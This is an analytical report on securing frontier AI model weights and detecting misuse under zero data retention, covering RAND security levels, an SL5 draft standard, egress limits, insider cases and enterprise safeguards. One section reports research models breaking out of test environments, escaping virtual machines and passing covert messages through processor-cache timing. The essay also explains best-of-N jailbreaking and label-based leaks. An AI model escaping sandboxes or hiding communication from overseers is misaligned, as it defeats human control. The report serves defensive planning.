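| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops, and monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
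| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | Weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found and can defeat several layers at once.

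The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a major state's highest-priority operation. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 yet. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, informally estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some still well below. That estimate is now a year and a half old.

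### Cheaper attackers

The levels are based on the assumption that skill is scarce, so only states can mount the best attacks. That assumption looked much weaker after December 1, 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its Zero Energy test. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The attacker had to gain administrative control of the part that held the research by recovering the hash of an administrator's password.

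OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier tests.

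The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside.

The test also fell well short of weight theft, because the models only had to retrieve a 16-byte password hash and never had to move a terabyte of data out undetected. It does show that a determined attacker with a few hundred dollars may soon be able to get administrator rights on a well-maintained network. Public models come with safeguards that make this harder, but AISI expects that open-weight models with similar skill could appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Datacenters should therefore plan for intruders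 who already have administrator rights and ensure those rights aren't enough to take the weights.

### What has to start years ahead

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the top security level, titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

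**Sites.** Every machine with a network path to the protected models has to be in a room the draft calls a Red Zone, built to an applicable part of the US rules for handling top intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps in the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which a spy could reconstruct data. The racks that process the weights have their own shielding, which cuts the power of these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Adding all this to a finished building full of running accelerators would be very expensive, so a lab that wants the option in 2028 has to design for it now.

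Accelerators must block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send each other, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the processor beside them for some of these protections. Chip designers have to build such features in before tapeout, when a design goes to the factory, so a lab that asks for them after the chip is on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

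**Staff.** Each job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the upper levels are also interviewed, as are their references. Screening repeats every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

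Private firms are most likely to need government help with staff screening. A company can use only the records that the law lets private employers see, which won't include what an intelligence service knows about an applicant's contacts. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest closing this gap through classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation. Government cooperation would also give labs access to stronger encryption devices and to a programme of trusted chip factories that private companies can't otherwise use. It could also settle who certifies the buildings. The draft leaves certification to the company's own security chief, but lists as an open question whether that is worth much.

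Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach that level. The proposal follows from the finding of the RAND study, which Nevo led, that companies couldn't reach it alone.

The draft standard's SL5 network protects models during training and internal use, but it has no outside connections, so a model on it can't serve customers over the internet. Serving them requires a copy somewhere less isolated, and the measures below matter most for that copy.

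### Counting the copies

A developer usually has many copies of a model. Training saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, at regular intervals. The developer also keeps backups, smaller versions for faster serving, copies for researchers and a copy in every region where customers use the model. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, because a thief who finds one can ignore the defences around the others.

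The task is to list every copy of the weights, assign each an owner, delete those that nobody needs and confine the rest to a few monitored systems. After that, any copy not on the list is a warning sign. However, keeping fewer copies makes it harder for a service to survive the loss of a datacenter, and researchers lose time when they have to request old checkpoints.

Model weights are harder to protect equally well when copies sit in different clouds. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a developer keeps weights at four sites and an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding at each, independently. The chance that the attacker succeeds at one or more sites is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the developer cuts the risk to 1% at three sites and leaves the fourth alone, the total is still about 8%. Most of that comes from the fourth site, which would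 leave a 5% risk even if the other three were perfectly secure.

Developers can protect model weights equally well on different equipment. Chip types differ in their support for confidential computing, but a developer can compensate at the weaker site by limiting outgoing data more tightly and giving fewer people access, or it can keep its most dangerous model off that platform. Customers who want the model in the cloud they already use will dislike that last option, but only it removes the risk of the model's weights being stolen from that platform.

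### Two people and a narrow door

Some jobs do require moving or decrypting the weights, and two-person approval prevents any employee from doing them alone. To copy a model to a new datacenter, for example, an engineer files a request that names the file, the destination and the reason. A second person approves it after checking that the destination is on the approved list and that its machines have passed attestation. A stronger version splits the decryption key into two parts, so that one person's part is useless even if they control the approval software. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two people to be a custodian at the highest sensitivity level.

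Two-person approval stops a lone insider, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. It fails when people approve requests out of habit. Somebody who sees fifty requests a day will soon stop reading them, and the log will show approvals within seconds, often by the same pair of people. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder. The requirement also slows repairs during an outage, so the company should decide beforehand which emergency actions one person may take alone. Shutting a system down is a good candidate, but exporting the weights should always need two people.

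Most researchers only need to use the weights, for example to run the model, train it further or measure what happens inside it. A hardened interface lets them do that without being able to read the weight file. A researcher might be able to measure how strongly one part of the network responds to a sentence, but not to download that part. In the stricter SL5 draft, the weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. Nobody can open a command line inside one. Experiments written by AI models run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

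Approved programs can still leak the model's weights in combination. For example, one might copy part of the model to a work area, and another might send that area's contents out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or merging each job into a single program that reviewers can check as a whole.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number must fall to the low tens, and others said this was neither feasible nor necessary. Better interfaces ease the dispute by letting hundreds of people use a model while only a dozen can copy its weights.

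### How long a terabyte takes

The time to move a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so moving one at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Limiting how fast data can leave the datacenter makes the transfer take longer.

| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
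| 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 144 days |

The middle row is roughly what a busy service needs. Suppose a model writes a million tokens a second across all its customers, or 86 billion a day. At four bytes per token, that is 4 million bytes, or 32 megabits, per second. If the developer sets the limit just high enough for these answers, a thief who uses all of it could get a terabyte out in about three days. Doing so would cut off the customers, which somebody would notice.

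A patient thief would use only the spare capacity. If customers need half the allowance on average, the other 16 Mbit/s carries a terabyte in 5.8 days without any customer noticing. The developer can catch this by using the number of tokens it charged for to estimate how many bytes should have left, then investigating any large excess. The check doesn't involve reading prompts or answers, so it also works for customers with zero data retention.

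The developer can also shrink the normal traffic. If compression cut answers to a quarter of their size, a limit of 8 Mbit/s would be enough, and stealing the terabyte would take 11.6 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. But thieves can also shrink the weights file by rounding each weight to fewer digits, which might halve its size and make the model only slightly worse.

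The right limit depends on how quickly the defenders would notice a theft and how long the model stays valuable. Raschka puts the lag of the best open-weight model at 93 days, so a thief who needs that long may get a model no better than a free download. A model with a rare and dangerous skill stays worth stealing for longer. The SL5 draft lists the number as an open question.

### Where the limit has to sit

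The 32 Mbit/s figure covers only answers. The building's main internet connection also carries customers' uploads and downloads, backups and other tenants' traffic. If that connection runs at 10 Gbit/s, a thief using 1% of it would move a terabyte in 22 hours, and 1% is easy to overlook. The limit therefore has to apply at the boundary of the machines that hold the weights, where almost nothing except answers needs to come out. Incoming traffic needs no limit, so developers can still load new models and data quickly.

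The limit also has to be in hardware that those machines can't reconfigure, because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off a limit that runs as software on the server. A separate device, or a link that physically can't exceed the limit, doesn't have this weakness.

Running the model in many small enclaves does little to slow theft of the weights if a thief can control all the enclaves. Suppose 100 enclaves each hold a full copy and write 10,000 tokens a second. Each needs only 0.32 Mbit/s of outbound bandwidth, and at that rate stealing a terabyte from one takes 289 days. A thief who controls all 100 can take a different hundredth from each and finish in about three days. The enclaves therefore need separate administrators and keys, or a limit on their combined output.

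RAND's experts disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly free, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Each view makes sense for some kinds of work. Text is tiny compared with the weights, so a limit hardly affects a chat service. But a model that makes video sends out far more data, and training spread across several sites constantly exchanges enormous updates. The SL5 draft requires transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted disks, and accepts that this may rule out some distributed training.

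Limiting network bandwidth does not stop someone from carrying model weights out on a disk, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Searches at the door and rules about devices therefore become more important once the network is too slow for stealing weights.

### The exits that OpenAI's models found

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it is to find every route from a research system to the internet. After the models behind July's Hugging Face attack broke out of their test environment, OpenAI cut most connections between its research systems and the internet, keeping a few for measurements, logs and logins. In September a research model used a configuration mistake to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

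During the repairs, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that some agents escaped their virtual machines. Others worked out how to pass messages to each other by changing the contents of a processor's fast memory and timing how long it took to load.

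OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of web pages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested barriers, which the company's strongest models keep testing: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines around them, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

Nobody has reported that any of these models took weights, and the September one reached only a chatbot. But a thief could send weights out by the same routes, and people tend to forget to limit routine connections for logs and logins. A logging service needs very little bandwidth. At 10 kilobits per second, sending a terabyte would take 25 years, so a tight limit would have kept the weights inside even with the flaw in place. It would not have stopped the model from sending a short message, so OpenAI needed the full cutoff to prevent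 that.

### Insiders, and secrets small enough to carry

On September 30 a team searching an OpenAI conference room for bugs found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with planting it, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. OpenAI says he meant to install more. Ifeng reported in November that he has pleaded not guilty, so the charge is still unproven.

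OpenAI has found no sign that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, so the case is little evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights. It is better evidence that somebody wanted to listen to its executives and that searches work, since the team found the device about two days after it was installed. RAND recommends routine sweeps for unauthorised devices from SL3 up. Suddenly cutting off the engineer's access would have alerted him that the company knew. OpenAI instead restricted his access in stages before suspending it, and timed his dismissal with the FBI, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

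Screening before hiring isn't enough, because people's debts, loyalties and grievances change. Thiergart and colleagues add continuous monitoring, reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs and on work after leaving. This is a lot to ask of people who could work elsewhere. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also forbid some of the monitoring. The labs also employ many foreigners whose records are harder to check.

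In the same month, Cathedral, a security start-up, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly, then used AI agents to attack the business software Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents found a way in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they saw meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages, but not source code or weights. Anthropic says its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, it turned off the affected services until their suppliers had fixed the flaws.

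This is mildly good news about the weights, because an intruder in the sales and personnel systems had not reached them. But the intrusion didn't test the weights' own defences, since the agents entered elsewhere and Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A hostile service would have stayed longer and could have used the messages to learn which employees work with the weights and how to approach them.

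Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. A useful research idea can fit in a few lines of text, which no egress limit will stop. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that such ideas are harder to contain than weights because they are in code, documents and people's heads. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that each person learns only what the job requires. A rival with the idea still needs the chips and data to train a model, so a leaked idea does harm more slowly than stolen weights, but a company can't get either one back.

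### What developers promise now

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model is rated "Critical". GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity, so it must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August, when it paused some training for two weeks and applied its strictest controls to Astra. It also reduced permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Since November, a model must also pass one safety review before staff can use it and another before public release.

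Outside standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a draft with basic recommendations, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, says the draft may shape what federal agencies require of suppliers. NIST (2026) also scheduled workshop talks in July on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft. The SL5 group is building mock datacenters with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme. None of this yet requires developers to reach a particular security level, and outsiders cannot verify most claims about weight security.

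### Whether it slows research too much

Supporters of the strictest measures admit that these measures are expensive and slow down work. Thiergart said in her talk that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that separating projects the way classified work usually requires would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a datacenter in the desert. OpenAI reported in August that tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

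Before OpenAI changed its rules, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that cutting datacenters off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for one company acting alone.

OpenAI has since partly answered this by training without live internet access while continuing to release models. InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. These restrictions are still much weaker than SL5, because they limit what the models can reach but don't require every researcher to work from a shielded room. The SL5 draft also suggests that researchers could avoid the desert by working in a hardened office in San Francisco,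 linked to the datacenter through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. The draft also leaves open whether such a link can resist a major state.

The draft also limits its strictest rules to a small area, the Weight Enclaves. Researchers run ordinary experiments outside them, where they can try code that hasn't been through full review. A lab can build the shielded rooms and order the right chips now, and start following the rules only when it has a model that needs them. This seems the best reply to the complaint about speed, because most of the early burden is construction, and the rules don't yet affect researchers.

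Adler's point about acting alone is harder to answer, because a company that spends more on security than its rivals bears the whole cost, while everybody benefits if a dangerous model's weights stay in the datacenter. Thiergart suggests rewarding secure labs with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. A government could also make a given security level a condition of its contracts, which would affect the labs that most want to sell to it.

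SL5 would be a poor use of money for a model that open models will match in three months. Good copy control, two-person approval and a hardware limit on output would protect it well enough, and they barely affect researchers who don't need to copy the weights. SL5's expensive measures make sense for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands for years, or that are close to doing AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have these models in mind.

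## Detecting misuse when customers want their data kept private

Keeping the weights in the datacenter does not stop a paying customer from asking the model for help with a crime. To catch that customer, a person or a program has to look at prompts and answers, often several days' worth at once. But banks, hospitals and law firms want a provider that doesn't store their data or let any outsider read it. This conflict kept many businesses from using Anthropic's strongest models in the summer of 2026, and by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had built products to work around it.

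### What one request can show

The classifiers on a hosted model usually check one exchange at a time. They can block an answer before it is sent without storing the exchange, so they work under zero data retention (ZDR). They are well suited to requests that are obviously dangerous on their own, such as one for a working exploit.

Checks that look at each conversation separately do badly when each request looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask both questions as part of the job. Someone who read the two conversations together would have a better chance of telling whether the user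 works for the company or is about to break into it.

Repeated attempts can also reveal an attacker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 78% (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). A check that examines each request separately treats the successful attempt as an ordinary request, but anyone with a log would see hundreds of nearly identical prompts refused just before it.

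Larger operations spread the work further. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) summarises a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, divided the tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A provider can catch some misuse without keeping any text. Most signs of a stolen key, such as calls at odd hours, show up in metadata. The provider could spot best-of-N attempts by storing a short fingerprint of each prompt and counting near matches. Even under its older ZDR agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But if a provider kept only a suspicion score for each request, Houze's intruder and the honest administrator would have about the same total. Keeping the text also lets a developer recheck old traffic when it learns of a new jailbreak. According to *Claude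 Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic gave research on jailbreaks as one of its reasons for keeping data.

So there is a good case for storing some text, but it's less clear for how long. Anthropic chose 30 days but, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out, has not argued that detection needs exactly that long. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps will get past a 30-day window, though few criminals would wait that long.

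### The 30-day rule

Under a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its "Covered Models" (Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar ability) for 30 days, on every cloud that sells them. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but companies with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements did. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* told them that using one of the new models would void the agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out.

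When a customer buys a model directly from Anthropic, Anthropic stores the text. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud provider stores it, which is a smaller concession for most companies because they already trust that provider with their databases. Microsoft Foundry customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to set up a separate Azure subscription to use the models.

The June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* lets staff open a conversation only if the company's systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and a log the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years instead of the usual 30 days.

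These protections are reasonable against a curious employee, but they do little for a law firm that must keep privileged documents from outsiders, even careful ones.

### How companies responded

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data breaks privacy rules such as Europe's GDPR. This probably overstates the law, since the GDPR lets companies use outside processors under contract. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a more convincing explanation. A company that adds another vendor with access to sensitive data has to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its auditors, which might take a bank most of a year.

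The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, had an objection unrelated to regulation. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. A leak would make the tests worthless, so the foundation had more to lose than most.

In September The Information reported that Nvidia, Palantir and other companies were restricting their staff's use of advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays the report and traces the problem to Anthropic's June change. Some companies demanded assurances about how the developers handle their data, and others limited which models employees could use and for which tasks. Many feared that developers would train models on their trade secrets.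 Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business customers' data by default, so the fear was partly misplaced. Still, customers can't check this from the outside, and a provider can't train on data it doesn't hold. Companies also complained that neither developer was clear about what metadata it collects.

The rule lasted less than three months in its original form for the customers who minded it most. In an August risk report, Anthropic called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests, but admitted the policy could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. They did not, and on August 19 OpenAI announced it would keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. On September 1 Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and gave eligible customers plain ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready.

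Those customers could then use the strongest public Claude models for weeks without the stored history that Anthropic had just called essential. The added risk may have been small because large, well-known companies are unlikely to run attacks themselves, but thieves do steal such companies' keys. As with datacenter security, a company that imposes a safeguard alone bears the whole burden, which in this case is lost customers.

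### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS entered public beta on November 23. It is available on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry will follow. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
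2. When an employee or program calls a Covered Model, the system writes an encrypted record to that storage and promptly deletes the temporary copy. The customer has to keep the record for 30 days.
3. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the records for patterns across requests. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that do more than the user intended.
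4. If the software finds something, it opens a Safety Case, which contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, without their text. The customer's security team receives it.
5. The team reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models, told her that the software does occasional 15-minute scans. The alert will therefore probably come some time after the misuse, and EFS is better at finding an attack in progress than at stopping its first step, which is still the job of the classifiers that check each request.

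The customer's own staff can't read the stored records directly either. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records are in a sealed format and may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. Anthropic probably seals them to prevent distillation. The customer's security team presumably needs its own readable logs to look up a flagged conversation, so a company that wanted EFS in order to keep no copy would end up with two.

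Storage costs very little. A bank that used 10 billion tokens a month would store about 40 gigabytes at four bytes a token, which costs around a dollar a month at typical cloud prices. Agents resend earlier parts of a conversation with each request, so the true cost could be many times higher, but it would still be small.

The features customers lose under EFS matter more. EFS covers requests through the Messages API, Anthropic's main interface. Customers using EFS can't start new work in batch processing, which handles large jobs in the background, or in Anthropic's service for running agents on its own machines. EFS doesn't protect uploaded files or code that runs on Anthropic's servers, and customers may not get an error message when they use these features.

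EFS is an improvement in who holds the data, but "zero retention" is a generous name for it because a full copy exists for 30 days. Popular AI distinguishes where a mandatory copy is stored from whether one exists. A court could order the customer to hand over records that plain ZDR would never have created. Anthropic's retention terms also let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR", with no stated exception for EFS. That is hard to reconcile with its promise that it can't read them, and a customer's lawyers should get a written explanation.

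### What OpenAI and the clouds offer

OpenAI's equivalent is called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related interactions that send OpenAI only a signal for the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert. If OpenAI takes action against an account, the customer can investigate in its own systems and decide whether to share the text in an appeal.

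OpenAI's current terms offer more arrangements than this, and some are much less private.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms for Covered Models | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS | The customer, for 30 days | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
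| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI reserves the right to move a ZDR customer to either of the last two arrangements for particular models, after written notice. Safety Retention is for investigating or preventing severe risks. The notice is fair to honest customers, but it also gives dishonest ones a chance to leave before the change. Under every arrangement, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, because US law requires companies to report them.

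In August the two developers still disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS, in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's position.

When a company buys Claude through a cloud provider, either the provider or Anthropic may process its data. Google sells two versions. Google manages one and processes the data under its own terms, as Amazon does on Bedrock. Anthropic manages the other and processes the data itself. Anthropic also processes the data on Microsoft Foundry, so a company that chose Foundry to deal only with Microsoft is still trusting Anthropic. A buyer on Google Cloud needs to check which version its contract covers before it tells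 its regulator who holds the data.

### Three designs and their gaps

EFS combines automated review with monitoring by the customer. OpenAI is testing a third method, processing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The three methods differ in how well they work against a dishonest customer and against a thief who has an honest customer's key.

| Design | A dishonest customer could | A thief with a valid key could | An honest customer gives up |
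|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inside a TEE | Probe it in private until something gets through | Pass every hardware check | Some speed, and help from staff who can see the problem |
| Automated review, no human readers | Learn which patterns the software misses | Imitate the employee's normal work | A quick human correction of false alarms |
| Monitoring by the customer | Ignore or explain away its own alerts | Do little for long, if somebody is watching | Staff time, and some of its employees' privacy |

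Once a machine passes attestation, the model and a classifier can run together in its protected memory, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). If the classifier finds a problem, it blocks the answer and sends out a label, and the machine then deletes the text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI researcher Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards this way, without wide access to users' data. OpenAI is testing a related product, Private Inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing.

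A TEE that keeps no record of earlier requests can miss the same misuse as any other check on a single request. If it stores its history outside in encrypted form, whoever controls the storage can delete records or put back an older copy. To guard against this, the software could chain the records by including in each one a hash of the one before, keep the latest hash where the customer can't change it, and refuse to serve a customer whose chain has a gap. EFS faces a similar risk because the customer administers the account that holds the records.

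The labels can also leak customers' text. A classifier that reports 16 kinds of harm at four levels of severity has 64 possible labels, so each label can carry 6 bits. Software that used the labels to smuggle out text could send 750 kilobytes over a million requests, about the length of a long novel. A limit of 100 alerts a day would cap the leak at 75 bytes a day. Customers would like to read the classifier's code to rule this out, but publishing it would help attackers practise against it. The best compromise is probably an outside auditor who can read the code and confirm its measurement.

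**Automated review without human readers.** *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to unlock the data to scan it, wherever the data is, so a promise that no employee can see the text doesn't mean the developer's systems can't. Customers still have to trust the developer not to change what the software looks for. When the comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

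False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose a bank's staff hold 200,000 sessions with a model each month, and the scanner wrongly flags one in a thousand, or 200 sessions. If it also catches two real incidents, about 1% of the alerts are genuine. A developer that acted on alerts alone would suspend many innocent users, and its staff couldn't read the conversations to find the mistakes. Someone has to check each alert, and under EFS that person works for the bank. At 20 minutes each, 202 alerts take 67 hours a month, a little under half of a full-time job.

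Monitoring by the customer is the strongest design against someone using stolen access, because the customer knows which projects exist and can ask an employee whether she was really testing the payroll system at three in the morning. It is nearly useless against a dishonest customer, since a front company would receive the alerts about its own attacks and close them. The developer would see only the category, severity and status of each case, though a long run of closed cases marked as cyberattacks should still make it suspicious.

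EFS is reasonably safe because Anthropic decides who gets it, and vetting customers takes the place of having staff read their conversations. If Anthropic opened EFS to every account, an attacker could easily keep evidence of misuse from the company.

### Three customers

| Customer | Main risk | Suitable arrangement | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large bank | A stolen key, or one bad employee | EFS, or OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Alerts, without text |
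| A verified security firm | Real attacks hidden among authorised ones | 30-day retention with human review, in a separate workspace | Flagged conversations |
| A new account | Nobody knows who it is | Standard terms, with all the classifiers on | Flagged conversations |

Banks are the kind of customer these products were made for. Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system. Such a bank has a reputation to protect, regulators who inspect it and a security team that already investigates its own staff. Its rules may forbid Anthropic employees from reading about an unannounced merger but allow its own compliance officers to. Anthropic gives up little by not reading the text, as long as the bank responds to the alerts it receives. I expect failures to come mainly from boredom, when someone who has closed 150 false alarms also closes a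 real one.

It is harder to decide how to monitor the security firm. Its authorised attacks resemble the misuse the scanner looks for, so they would trigger automated alerts all day. The firm also has access to a model with fewer restrictions, so a stolen key would be more useful to an attacker. A reviewer who can compare the conversation with the firm's authorisation to test the target system can tell within minutes whether an attack is legitimate, and Anthropic requires human review by default for its verified security users. But the firm's prompts describe unfixed flaws in its clients' systems, and the clients will not want anyone else to store those details.

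Anthropic lets an organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) switch on 30-day retention for a single workspace and keep ZDR on the others. The firm could use the more permissive model in that workspace for clients who agree to retention, and handle its contracts, invoices and other correspondence under ZDR with a weaker model. Clients who refuse would have to accept a less capable model or pay for testing on an open-weight model that the firm runs itself.

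New accounts get the least privacy because the developer can't tell an honest start-up with a confidential idea from someone who signed up with a stolen card. Keeping the text for 30 days is a modest precaution that lets a reviewer catch misuse and clear honest customers flagged by mistake. A start-up that can't accept this can choose a model that the rule doesn't cover, and over time it can qualify for more privacy by growing, passing checks and signing a contract. Individuals can't qualify this way, because OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention (ZDR) on its consumer plans and Anthropic also keeps its consumers' conversations. A journalist or a patient may need privacy as much as a bank does, and their most private option is to run an open-weight model on a machine they control.

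## Cutting off access

Most controls determine who can start using a model. A developer, cloud operator or government may also need to cut off someone who is already using one, because of a stolen key, misuse or a new law. The way the user runs the model affects how quickly the cutoff works and what the user keeps.

### Ending access on each route

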